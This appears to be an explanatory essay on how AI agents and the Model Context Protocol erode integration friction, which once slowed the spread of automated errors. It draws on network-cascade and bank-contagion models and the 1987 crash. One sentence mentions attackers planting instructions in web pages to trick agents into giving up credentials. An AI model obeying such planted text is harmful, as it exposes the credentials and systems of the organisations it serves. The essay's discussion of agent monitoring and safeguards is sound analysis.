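# Integration Friction as an Accidental Brake on Automated Actions

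## How integration friction slows automated actions

Integration friction is the time, money and effort it takes to make one computer system act on another's data or instructions. Most organisations run many programs, built by different people at different times for different purposes, and these programs exchange nothing until somebody connects them. For decades, connecting them was slow and expensive, which limited how many automated actions a company or market could chain together and how far a mistake could spread before a person noticed it. Nobody intended the friction as a safeguard. AI agents (language models that plan and act through software tools, in repeated steps, towards a goal) can now write and run many of these connections, so the friction is decreasing. This may raise systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads until a whole market, network or service stops working. People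 disagree about whether it will, and about what should replace the friction if it does.

### Retyping, nightly files and live connectors

Suppose a wholesaler keeps orders in one program and bills in another, and a clerk reads each order off one screen and types it into the other. O'Reilly's *Batch Transfer Latency*, a chapter from a handbook on linking business software, describes how this sort of rekeying makes records always lag behind events, so a firm may not know what it has in stock at a given moment and ties up capital as a result. The clerk also makes typing errors. But the clerk reads every order, and may well call to check if a corner shop asks for 10,000 kettles.

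Later the wholesaler replaces the retyping with a nightly file. The ordering program writes out the day's orders, and the billing program loads them before morning. Hohpe (2002), in *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, traces the practice to mainframe computers, which already ran nightly cycles and so offered a convenient time to move data. At the US National Institutes of Health, according to NIH's *Data Consistency Pattern*, a nightly file from one application to another was still the most common way of keeping records consistent.

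Finally, the wholesaler buys a connector, software that lets one system read from or act on another. An order now reaches the billing program within about a second, without anyone looking at it. The connector usually needs a translation layer, software that converts one system's data or commands into the form the other expects. Writing that layer can be the hardest part of the job, because the two systems may use the same word for different things, and changing the file format won't fix that. *Integration Styles* (Fowler, 2003) describes an oil company whose geological database counts each drilled hole as a well, while its production database counts several holes under one piece of equipment as a single well.

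The three arrangements require effort at different stages. Set-up friction is the one-time work of building a connection, and it limits how many connections exist. Running friction is the delay or effort each time something passes through a connection, and it limits how fast actions chain. The clerk needs almost no set-up but a great deal of running effort, and the live connector is the reverse. Falconi, Lombardo and colleagues (2024), in *Data Friction*, make nearly the same distinction in terms borrowed from physics. Their static friction is the effort of implementing a data pipeline multiplied by a coefficient, and their dynamic friction is the effort of moving data through it multiplied by a second coefficient. In their example, a hospital writes a script once to convert patient records from one format to another, and the coefficient for static friction falls as the hospital reuses the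 script for later exchanges. Falconi and colleagues treat friction purely as an obstacle to sharing, as most engineers have.

Running friction adds up with each hand-over between systems. In Hohpe's example, a single customer order may require checking the customer's standing, checking stock, quoting shipping, calculating tax and sending a bill, and can easily cross five or six systems. An order that crosses six systems has five hand-overs, so it would take five nights if each one waited for a nightly file, but only seconds with live connectors.

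Set-up friction stops errors rather than delaying them, because an error cannot pass directly between two programs that nobody has connected. A firm with 100 programs has 4,950 possible pairs to connect. As long as each connection takes weeks of a specialist's time, the firm will build only the few that are clearly worth the work, and a fault in one program will be able to spread to few others.

### How speed multiplies an error

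Some automated actions compound: their results trigger further and larger actions. A restocking program that counts its own last order as customer demand, and so orders twice as much the next time, is a simple case. Two durations decide how bad this gets. Cycle time is the time from one automated action to the next one it triggers. Stopping time is the time from the first wrong action until a person or a safeguard halts the process. If an error starts at size D and grows by a factor g each cycle, then

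damage at the stop = D × g^(stopping time / cycle time)

If a $100 error doubles every cycle and somebody stops it after 60 minutes, it will have grown to $400 with 30-minute cycles, but to $409,600 with 5-minute cycles. Many errors only repeat, however, as when a connector applies the same wrong discount once per cycle, and the damage from these grows in proportion to time.

| Cycle time | Cycles in 60 minutes | $100 error that doubles each cycle | Fault that loses a fresh $100 each cycle |
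|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | $400 | $200 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | $409,600 | $1,200 |

A cycle that runs six times faster makes the repeating fault six times worse and the compounding fault 1,024 times worse. The case for friction as a brake therefore depends heavily on how often automated errors compound, and for how long. No real process doubles indefinitely, because it eventually runs out of money, stock or counterparties, and the formula applies only until then.

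The damage depends on the ratio of stopping time to cycle time, so slower integration is not always safer. A nightly file sets the cycle time at one day. If somebody catches the doubling error after two days, the damage is $400. If the report that would reveal the error also arrives through slow files, and nobody sees it for twelve days, the damage is $409,600, the same as with the five-minute connector. The retyping clerk is a better brake than the nightly file because the clerk lengthens the cycle and, by reading each order, may also shorten the stopping time.

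When g is less than 1, each cycle shrinks the error, so a faster connection is safer. If every cycle halves a $100 error, 30-minute cycles leave $25 after an hour and 5-minute cycles leave about two cents.

### When delay makes an error worse

Slow links between systems delay corrections as well as mistakes. Fowler describes a customer who reports a change of address. The customer system records it, but the billing system sends that day's bill to the old address because the nightly file has not yet gone out. If the customer tells two departments and one of them mistypes the street, the firm holds two addresses and somebody has to work out which is right. Fowler says such conflicts become more likely and more painful as the gap between transfers grows. When several programs share one database, the gap is so small that errors are much easier to find and fix.

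Late corrections can do something worse than arrive late. Imagine a warehouse where x is the surplus stock, in units, and a program removes 80 per cent of the surplus each day. The program works from a figure that is d days old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.8·x(t−d)

A surplus of 100 units appears on day 0, after no previous surplus. When d = 0, the program removes 80 units, then 80 per cent of the remaining 20, and the surplus is soon gone. When d = 1, the program removes nothing on the first day because it is still reading the previous day's figure, which is zero. It removes 80 units on day 2 and another 80 on day 3, because the figure it reads is still 100, and the surplus becomes a shortage of 60.

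| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | −60 | −76 | −28 | 33 | 55 | 29 | −15 | −38 |
| d = 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | −60 | −140 | −156 | −108 | 4 | 129 | 215 |

With a one-day delay, the stock overshoots in both directions, but the swings shrink (100, then −76, then 55) and die out. With a two-day delay, the program removes 80 units three times before its data show the first removal. The shortage reaches 156, the program then over-orders to a surplus of 215, and the next shortage is about 320. Each swing is wider than the last, even though the rule is the same as with the one-day delay and only the data are older.

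The swings result from both the delay and the size of the correction, since correcting 80 per cent of the surplus is too forceful when the figure is two days old. With that delay, the swings die out only if the program corrects less than about 62 per cent of the surplus each day. Slow links are therefore tolerable if corrections are gentle, but errors then last longer. The nightly file delays the next copy of a mistake, which is protective, but it also delays the correction, which does harm.

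### Perrow, Surden and desirable inefficiency

The idea that slack can protect a system is older than the software. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and later summarised it in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, but together they interacted in ways that the designers had not foreseen and the training had not covered, and more than half of the core melted. Perrow holds that such accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, with tight coupling, where a failure in one part spreads quickly to the rest. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled,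 because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a mistaken decision before it has had much effect.

According to an online *Book Review* of Perrow's work, a system is not tightly coupled if everything happens slowly on the scale of human thinking. *Normal Accidents*, a summary from AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research, emphasizes instead that a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it has begun. Both descriptions fit the move from nightly files to live connectors.

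In Perrow's list of characteristics, loosely coupled systems have buffers that are "fortuitously available", while tightly coupled systems have only the buffers their designers put there. A nightly file transfer is a fortuitous buffer, because its builders wanted only to move data but it also gives people a night to notice a problem. Without it, on Perrow's scheme, the firm has only the buffers it adds deliberately.

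Perrow doubted that design could help much, and thought society should abandon, sharply scale back or completely redesign some systems with catastrophic potential. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does tend to add complexity. They argue that engineers can also loosen the coupling between a system's parts, as in air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, restricts how one sector hands an aircraft to the next, and keeps enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow's entry also cites these separation rules as a successful case of loosening, so they disagree mainly about how often this can work.

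A second source is privacy law. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, observes that much of what people take for a right to privacy never rested on any law. Court records have long contained Social Security numbers and financial details. Anyone was allowed to look for them, but doing so meant visiting the records office, making repeated requests to a clerk and searching through thousands of pages. This labour protected people about as well as a statute would have. Surden calls such an obstacle a "latent structural constraint". It comes from the state of technology and nobody designed it, unlike a fence, which is built to keep others out. The protection disappeared once courts put their documents on searchable websites.

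Most of the consequences Surden draws from latent constraints also apply to integration friction. While a latent constraint holds, it is stronger than a law, because people can choose to break a law and risk the penalty. But any technology that makes the constrained activity easier can remove the constraint abruptly. Policymakers rarely anticipate this, because nobody investigates what is holding back an unwanted activity until it stops working. For the same reason, the absence of a law does not show that anyone decided to leave the matter unprotected. Latent constraints are also crude, since searching paper files is as much work for a historian as for an identity thief.

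Because of that last point, Surden recommends working through three questions, preferably before the technology has spread, rather than simply restoring what it removed. What effort or expense does the technology reduce? Which unwanted activities did that effort or expense hold back? What other mechanism could restrain those activities without restraining the useful ones? Copyright is a precedent of sorts. The labour of duplicating a book once prevented much of the copying that copyright law prohibits, and when photocopiers and the internet removed that labour, publishers tried to restore the difficulty with software locks.

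Surden writes about people who weigh costs and decide not to act. An error in an automated chain involves no such decision, so applying Surden's account to integration friction is an analogy. It fits set-up friction best, because Surden describes conduct as either blocked or free, and a connection likewise either exists or does not. It fits running friction less well, because running friction varies by degree.

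*Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), by the legal scholar Ohm and the computer scientist Frankle, is concerned with degrees of inefficiency and presents its proposal as one that "picks up where Surden's left off". Ohm and Frankle had noticed engineers making systems slower on purpose. The stock exchange IEX, for example, sends all trading communication through thirty-eight miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This adds a delay of 350 microseconds, which is meant to stop very fast traders from exploiting other people's pending orders. Ohm and Frankle define a desirably inefficient system as one that solves a basic problem (here, trading shares) less efficiently than it could, in order to solve an "enhanced" problem where success depends on human judgement (here, trading them fairly). That judgement can be disputed, and high-frequency traders say that IEX is the unfair party.

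Ohm and Frankle argue that deliberate delays have an advantage over accidental ones because designers can tune them. IEX, for example, could shorten or lengthen its cable. The iPhone imposes no wait for the first four wrong passcodes, one minute after the fifth, five after the sixth, fifteen after the seventh and eighth, and an hour after the ninth. These waits barely affect an owner who mistypes, but they keep a thief from working through the possible passcodes. The delays caused by nightly files never distinguished between users in this way. Ohm and Frankle suggest that regulators could use the same flexibility to imitate a lost natural barrier closely, for instance by requiring a delay before a face-recognition service returns a stranger's name.

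Their category excludes anything non-digital, so speed bumps count only as forerunners. It also excludes software that merely slows down to human pace, such as a racing game, and a pause meant only to let a person keep up with a machine comes close to being excluded for the same reason. Deliberate friction is a broader term that covers any delay, limit, pause or check that someone adds on purpose to keep errors small or stoppable.

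### A brake, a hazard or a poor substitute

Integration friction may have been useful as a brake. The best arguments for this are the growth formula and Perrow's point about fortuitous buffers. Integration practice also offers some support. Hohpe notes that if the receiving system is down, a file can wait until it is ready, whereas a direct live link leaves the sending system waiting until it times out. The slower method therefore helps keep a failure in one system from spreading to another.

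Others see friction chiefly as a source of failure. *Science friction* (Edwards, Mayernik and colleagues, 2011), a study of how environmental scientists share data, describes friction as the time, energy and attention needed to move data across an interface. Data can also get garbled, misread or lost at each interface. Historical weather records crossed so many borders and institutions that many never reached a central collector, or reached it full of errors. Preventing such problems takes considerable work. Some interviewees estimated that it took up to two full days to document each of the hundreds of runs in one climate-modelling project. On this view, a firm that keeps its retyping clerk for safety's sake will keep introducing mistakes, and the warehouse example shows how a slow link can turn a sound correction into a new fault.

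On a third view, friction sometimes stopped errors, but that is not a reason to keep it. Accidental friction slows good and bad actions alike, nobody chose how strong it is, and it may delay efforts to stop an error as much as it delays the error's spread. Designed limits could do the same job with fewer drawbacks. In a small example from Hohpe's account of messaging systems, a queue holds each message until the receiver is ready, so the sender can carry on and the firm gets the buffering of a nightly file without the overnight wait. Other candidates are a circuit breaker (a rule that automatically pauses activity once a set threshold is crossed), a rate limit (a cap on how many actions, or how much money or capacity, may pass in a given time) and a staged rollout, in which engineers apply a change to a small part of a system and widen it only if nothing breaks.

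These positions are partly compatible. Friction may have been a brake in some places and a hazard in others, depending on whether errors compounded, how long a cycle took, and how long people took to stop the process, all of which can in principle be measured. It is harder to find an incident in which only the integration work changed, because a firm that replaces a clerk with a connector usually changes its volume and staffing at the same time. The best-documented failures, in markets and cloud services, involved systems already connected by fast links, so they are better evidence about speed and tight coupling than about the work of connecting systems.

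## How AI agents remove the work of connecting systems

A developer would once have needed weeks to build the wholesaler's connector between its sales database and its billing system. The developer first asks the owners of both systems for access. The billing manager wants to know what the connection is for, and may let it read invoices but not create them. The developer then maps the fields, deciding which field in one system corresponds to which in the other. The sales database has a field named "amount" and the billing system has one named "total", and the developer learns only by talking to a salesperson and an accountant that the first leaves out tax and the second includes it. The developer then writes the code that translates records between the systems and tests it on a copy of last month's sales, where perhaps a refund comes out as a new invoice. A security reviewer checks where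 the connector keeps its password and what else that password opens. After launch, the billing vendor will sooner or later rename a field, and the connector will stop working until somebody repairs it.

An AI agent with the right credentials can do most of the work of connecting systems in one session. It reads the documentation for each system's API (application programming interface, the set of commands a program offers to other programs), matches the fields by name and description, writes the code that connects them, runs it, and fixes it if it returns an error. If a billing system has no API, the agent can enter and submit each invoice through the ordinary web page, as a clerk would.

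These two methods differ in running friction. An adapter is ordinary code, so once written, it runs in a fraction of a second and treats every order the same way. An agent that works through the web page is slower and may handle two identical orders differently, because it interprets the page anew each time.

### Checks that nobody designed

Testing and security review are deliberate checks, and a company can require them no matter who writes the code. The other steps caught errors by accident. Through the access request, the billing manager learned that the connection existed and whom to call if strange invoices appeared. To map the fields, two people who knew the data had to compare their definitions. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) observes that cost kept firms from building many possible connections.

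Even the connector's fragility helped prevent errors. When the vendor renamed a field, the old connector usually broke, so it couldn't send wrong invoices. An agent can adapt to the new name and keep running, whether or not it has guessed the field's meaning correctly.

None of these checks was reliable. A hurried developer could guess at the meaning of "total" as easily as an agent can, and a busy manager could approve an access request without reading it. But agents have a particular weakness here. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that agents do best in software engineering because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly, and that they struggle most without such immediate feedback. Integration work provides this feedback only some of the time. If an adapter crashes,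 it produces an error message and the agent tries again, but if it confuses the price before tax with the price after tax, it runs without an error, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

### Universal interoperability

Marro and Torr, two engineers at the University of Oxford, welcome agents taking over the work of connecting systems. In their account, services stay separate because connecting them is expensive and large platforms profit from keeping it that way, since customers who can't take their data elsewhere tend to stay. Agents make translation between formats nearly free, and they can use any web page that a person can, so a platform gains little by withholding its API. Marro and Torr call the result universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services can exchange data, call each other's functions and coordinate their work through adapters that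 an AI supplies. They think this is "effectively unavoidable" and that it reduces weeks of engineering to a handful of prompts, although they offer no measured times.

The benefit they stress most is competition. A customer could move years of records to a rival service, or use two services at once and keep them in sync. A charity or local council with an old computer system and no programmers could connect it to modern ones. Companies would also be more resilient because of failover, which means switching automatically to another provider when the first one fails. If the wholesaler's card processor goes down, an agent could connect to a second one and keep taking payments. Without an agent, the wholesaler would have needed to build the second connection in advance, even though it might never be used.

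Marro and Torr concede that agents bring risks. An agent may corrupt data without any alarm by inventing a correspondence between fields or leaving out an important one. Small differences in a prompt or a web page can change what it does. Every prompt and parsing rule is more software to maintain, and because these pieces depend on one another, a change to a model or a connected service can cause cascading failures that are hard to diagnose. Attackers can plant instructions in a web page that trick an agent into giving up credentials. People also become worse at stepping in, a point Marro and Torr take from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her essay "Ironies of Automation" argued that operators who only monitor a process lose the ability to take over when it fails unexpectedly.

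They think engineering and governance can handle all of these problems. They reject confining agents to narrow tasks that a person has approved, with a checkpoint before each outside interaction, because it would give up most of the flexibility that makes agents worth using. They prefer a signed document listing what an agent may reach and how often, an isolated environment for it to run in, and continuous monitoring. They also want clear procedures for stopping an agent or reversing its actions when it exceeds its limits.

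Marro and Torr make a persuasive case for competition, but they treat the effort of integration only as a drawback. Most of the risks they list come from the same change as the benefits. When an agent connects the wholesaler to a new card processor in minutes, no accountant is there to ask how that processor records refunds, as one would have been before. Whether the faster connection is worth losing that check depends on how well the permission documents and monitoring work, and much of this tooling existed only as research prototypes when Marro and Torr wrote.

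### The Model Context Protocol

Much of the recent fall in set-up friction comes from a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began building it in the summer of 2024, and the AI company Anthropic released it that November. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to a neutral body, the Agentic AI Foundation.

The owner of a program puts an MCP server in front of it, a small piece of software that offers a list of tools, each with a name and a description. A billing server might offer "find customer" and "create invoice". The agent fetches the list, chooses a tool, and sends a request with the tool's name and details such as the customer and the amount. To connect sales with billing, the agent calls a tool on the sales server, reads the result, and uses it to fill in a request to the billing server. The language model replaces the translation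 layer.

A firm with 100 programs therefore needs 100 servers, one per program, instead of a separate connector for each pair it wants to link. An agent with access to all the servers can carry data between any of the 4,950 pairs. Such a link may last only for the few minutes of a task, and it doesn't appear on any list of the firm's connections because nobody decided to build it.

Use of the protocol has grown quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often download a kit again each time they rebuild a program, so counts of actual requests are better evidence. By August 2026, MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January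 level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), although this multiple doesn't show how many calls were made. Agents now make nearly a fifth of all interactive queries at Honeycomb, whose customers use it to examine how their software is behaving.

A revision in July 2026 also made servers easier to run. Previously, a server had to store the state of each conversation with an agent, which made it awkward to spread the work over many machines. Now every request carries all the information needed to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond, and a provider can meet rising demand by adding copies.

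### What still slows agents down

Credentials remain the largest obstacle. In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported that authorization takes more of developers' integration time than anything else. An agent can't create an invoice until someone with authority over the billing system gives it access, and that person can still let it read records but not write them.

This obstacle is shrinking too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connector once for a whole organisation, so each employee has it from their first login. The administrator still approves access, but before anyone knows which tasks the agents will use it for. This procedure has no obvious point at which the billing manager would ask what the connection is for.

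Differences in meaning are harder to remove, because MCP standardizes the form of a request but does not define terms such as "amount". Marro and Torr point out that API descriptions leave out business rules that their writers expected developers to know. Agents fill these gaps by trial and error, submitting requests and adjusting when they fail. This is harmless on a copy of last month's data, but on a live billing system a trial request may send a customer a real invoice.

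Providers also slow agents down deliberately. Most APIs have rate limits. Many websites forbid automated access in their terms of service, and some use technical defences. For example, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, leads suspected AI crawlers through a maze of decoy pages. These measures protect the provider from unwanted traffic, so they do little to prevent the customer's own mistakes, such as an agent sending 1,000 wrong invoices a minute within a limit of 1,000 requests a minute.

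The new version of MCP makes it easier to add deliberate friction through more precise limits. Each request now carries the tool's name in its header, where a gateway can read it without opening the contents. The wholesaler could cap "create invoice" at 50 an hour and leave "find customer" unlimited. A tool can also add deliberate friction by pausing partway through to ask the user for missing information or a confirmation. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before its tools start a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data. The feature has been generally available to Claude users since November, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026).

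### How failures spread through a network

When connecting systems takes less work, more of them get connected. In mathematical models of networks, a fault travels further through a denser network only under certain conditions.

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a model of falling sand to study overload. Grains land at random on the nodes of a network, and each node's capacity equals its number of links. A node with too much sand topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Most of these cascades are small and a few are enormous, as with blackouts in power grids.

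The main simulation joined two networks of 2,000 nodes. Every node had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of either network fell by 70 per cent, then climbed again as p rose further.

The first links help because they let load escape. In this set-up, a toppling node causes on average

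1 − p/4 further topplings in its own network, and p/4 in the other.

At p = 0.075 the first figure is about 0.981. This reduction of about 2 per cent applies at every step of a cascade, so over 50 steps it compounds to a reduction of about 61 per cent if none of the load returns. Little usually returns, because most cascades die out quickly in the neighbouring network. With many links, however, the load comes back more easily and the neighbour's own cascades cross over more often. Each new link also raises the capacity of the nodes at its two ends, so more sand accumulates before anything topples, and the largest cascades have more load to spread.

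An intermediate level of connection is therefore safest for each network considered alone. The two networks together have no such optimum, because the largest cascades overall grow as links are added. The growth is fairly small, and Brummitt and colleagues attributed it to the added capacity because it almost disappeared when they rewired existing links instead of adding new ones. The best level can also differ between the two networks. When one had three internal links per node and the other had four, the first was safest at a p of about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3.

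Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, reach a different condition, the size of the shock. Their model concerns banks that lend to one another and that must pay certain senior creditors, such as depositors, first. Take ten banks that each earn 160 and owe their depositors 150, which leaves a cushion of 10. Each has also borrowed 100 from other banks and lent 100 to them. One bank then loses part of its earnings, and a failing bank can raise nothing by selling its long-term investments. The model's dividing line between a small and a large shock is the sum of all the cushions:

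ε* = n(a − v) = 10 × (160 − 150) = 100

where n is the number of banks, a is what each earns and v is what each owes its senior creditors. Solving the model for one loss on each side of that line gives the following numbers of defaults.

| Pattern of lending | Defaults after a loss of 55 | Defaults after a loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends equally to all nine others | 1 | 10 |
| Each bank lends to one other, in a ring | 5 | 10 |
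| Two separate groups of five, each fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

A loss of 55 uses up the first bank's cushion and leaves it 45 short. In the fully linked network, its nine creditors lose 5 each and all survive. In the ring, one creditor loses all 45, covers 10 and passes on a shortfall of 35, and the defaults continue until the sixth bank absorbs the last 5.

A loss of 150 exceeds the ten banks' combined cushions, so every bank fails when they are fully linked. With two separate groups, the loss stays in the first group and the five banks in the other survive. The stricken bank's depositors bear the uncovered loss, which is 100 with two groups and 50 with full linkage. Dense links make the best use of healthy banks' cushions, while sparse links push losses onto senior creditors before they can reach other banks. When the cushions are too small for the shock, only pushing losses onto senior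 creditors can save any banks.

### Copied errors

Both models depend on what passes along the links. Load and losses can be divided, so ten neighbours can each take a tenth. Acemoglu and colleagues note that density stops mattering if banks' effects on one another are linear, because good and bad shocks then cancel out. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey, likewise finds that such results vary with the model and the type of contract.

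Failover involves load that can be divided. When one card processor fails, its customers' payments move to other processors, which absorb them as the neighbouring network absorbs load in the sand model, until the diverted payments exceed the processors' capacity.

If the sales database sends a wrong price to ten systems, however, each receives the whole error, and adding more systems does not help absorb it. A better model is the branching process, which Brummitt and colleagues also use. In this model, an error dies out if each instance causes fewer than one new instance on average. Suppose each system that accepts a wrong price passes it to k others, and each of those accepts it with probability q. Each error then causes k × q new errors on average. With two links and a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, that is 0.8, and the error reaches five systems on average before it dies out. With ten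 links and the same chance of acceptance, it is 4, and the error spreads until there are no new systems to reach. To bring the figure back to 0.8, each system would have to catch 92 per cent of wrong prices instead of 60.

For copied errors, more connections do mean more systemic risk unless the check at each connection improves at least in proportion. Manual integration limited k because it was expensive, and it lowered q because it required people to talk to each other. Agents raise k, and they may also raise q, since a mistaken mapping produces data in exactly the format the receiving system expects. If agents become better than people at spotting implausible prices, q could fall enough to compensate. The branching model identifies what to measure, and the answer may differ between kinds of data.

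Real connections are also far less evenly distributed than those in the two network models, where every node has about the same number of links. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a December 2026 count by the tracking site AgentMarketIndex, lists 78,140 servers, but ten of them account for 77 per cent of installs among the 200 most popular. A faulty update to one of those ten could affect thousands of firms at once, which is closer to the large shock in the banking model than to the small one.

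The firms that choose these connections have little reason to consider such effects. In the working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu and colleagues say that banks consider how their failure would hurt their immediate creditors but ignore the consequences further along the network, so they may form networks that are inefficient for society. Similarly, the wholesaler can test how its sales agent affects its own billing, but it can't see what a customer's purchasing agent does with the invoice. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

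## The 1987 crash and the slow link between two markets

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. On the two worst days of the 1929 crash, it fell 12.8 and 11.7 per cent. Much of the argument about 1987 concerns the link between two markets, one for shares in New York and one for futures in Chicago. The link was electronic and normally quick, but it jammed on the Monday afternoon. The presidential commission that investigated the crash thought the jam had made matters worse, which counts against the idea that slow links contain trouble. The case mainly tests running friction, because traders had used the link for years and nobody had to build it.

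### Futures, arbitrage and portfolio insurance

A stock-index future is a contract whose value follows a whole basket of shares, such as those in the S&P 500 index. Investors traded the shares at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the S&P 500 futures at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Futures were a cheap way to trade the entire market at once. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, calculated that a professional could take a $130,000 position in futures with a deposit of $7,500, while the same position in shares required about $35,000.

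Index arbitrage keeps the two prices in line. A future normally costs slightly more than the shares behind it, and the two prices must meet when the contract expires. If the future becomes unusually cheap, an arbitrageur buys it, sells the shares and keeps the difference. The purchases raise the futures price and the sales lower share prices, so the gap closes. Heavy selling of futures in Chicago therefore leads to selling of shares in New York within minutes.

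Portfolio insurance was a formula for limiting a pension fund's losses by selling as prices fell and buying as they rose. A typical formula required a fund to sell more than 20 per cent of its shares after a 10 per cent fall in prices. Its use had grown more than fourfold during 1987, to cover $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October. Most insurers sold futures instead of shares, partly because several had no authority over their clients' shares. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) explains that they ran their models periodically and traded in batches, because constant recalculation took time and the trading costs added up. Even so, one insurer's sale might lower the price enough to trigger the next.

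Arbitrageurs sold their shares through the exchange's Designated Order Turnaround system (DOT), which sent orders electronically to the trading post of the specialist, the dealer responsible for a particular share. According to Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, DOT dated from 1976 and spared firms from needing large numbers of floor brokers to carry paper tickets to the specialists. But the last step was still mechanical. Keith and Grody's *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* describes a printer at the post that produced a card for the specialist to mark by hand. Traders who had rejected more ambitious automation accepted the cards because they looked like ordinary order tickets. For 1986 the exchange had planned on 125 million shares a day and aimed for a capacity of 500 million, but on 19 October 1987 investors traded 604 million.

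### Monday 19 October

The market had fallen about 10 per cent in the three days before the weekend. On the lower estimate of the sums insured, the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales by Friday's close, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see this backlog and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

On Monday morning, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that many specialists did not open trading in their shares. At 10:00, trading had still not opened in 95 of the S&P 500 shares, which made up 30 per cent of the index. The index uses each share's latest price, so it used Friday's prices for these. Futures had opened on time and much lower, which made them look very cheap compared with the index. Arbitrageurs sold shares through DOT at whatever price they could get, planning to buy futures afterwards. When the shares opened, the arbitrageurs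 found that they had sold far below the prices used in the index. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures, and both markets rallied for roughly an hour. The old prices had caused unwarranted selling and then a rally, much like the effect of the late stock figures in the warehouse.

Some of the gap between the markets was therefore a measurement error. *The MMI Cash-Futures Spread On October 19, 1987*, a study of a 20-share index, attributes the gap in the first two hours to the use of Friday's prices, and most of the later gap to how fast prices were changing. Share and futures prices from about the same moment were not far apart. But traders had to act on the figures they could see at the time.

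Around 11:40 the insurers' selling ended the rally. By then one large fund was also selling shares directly, in 13 batches of just under $100 million each. Financial History (2018) identifies the seller as Wells Fargo Investment Advisors, acting for General Motors' fund. Over the day, firms sent DOT orders for 396 million shares, which at times overwhelmed the printers at some posts. An order could reach the specialist long after its sender had seen the price, and some reports of completed trades came back more than an hour late.

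At about 2 p.m. arbitrageurs began to withdraw because they could no longer tell what price they would get. This left fewer sellers of shares in New York and fewer buyers of futures in Chicago, and futures sank to about 20 index points below the shares. The discount deterred people from buying shares because it seemed to forecast further falls and made shares look expensive. By the close, S&P 500 futures had lost 29 per cent.

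### Tuesday 20 October

Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and shares opened sharply higher. But the NYSE barred firms from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account. *Financial Markets* (1988), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes this as a request that members keep all program trades (computerised trades in baskets of shares) off the system. Only the few firms that could carry their orders to the trading posts by hand could still do arbitrage.

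With few arbitrageurs to buy them, futures fell 27 per cent between 10:00 and 12:15. At their lowest point they implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual index was above 1,700. The Chicago exchange, believing that the NYSE was about to close, then suspended futures trading until just after 1:00. In the afternoon a series of companies announced share buybacks, and the Dow closed about 100 points up.

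Money also moved slowly between the markets. Traders who lost on futures had to pay the clearing house, which guarantees trades, within the day, but it did not pay the winners until the next day. On Tuesday two firms waited until after 3 p.m. for about $1.5 billion. Carlson adds that computer problems had disrupted transfers between New York and Chicago for two and a half hours. The delay did harm because late payment looked like insolvency. False rumours spread that the clearing house was failing, and some investors stopped buying futures.

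### Why the markets separated

The Brady Commission concluded that shares, futures and options were economically one market, and that many of October's problems arose when its parts stopped acting as one. Portfolio insurers had wrongly assumed that Chicago offered a separate pool of buyers large enough to absorb their sales. Permissions also kept buyers and sellers apart, because many insurers could sell only futures and many investors who might have welcomed a bargain could buy only shares. These permissions resemble set-up friction because they determined which connections existed.

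Kleidon and Whaley (1992), in *One Market*, also studied how closely the markets moved together, and attributed their separation primarily to an antiquated mechanism for processing share orders. They concluded that efficient execution might integrate the markets better than further restrictions such as the circuit breakers and coordinated deposit rules that earlier studies had recommended.

That is good evidence against treating any slow link as a safeguard. But it explains only why the markets separated, not why they fell. By 2 p.m. on Monday, the Dow had already lost about 300 of the day's 508 points, and arbitrage had been working for most of that time.

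### Did the jam also hold back selling?

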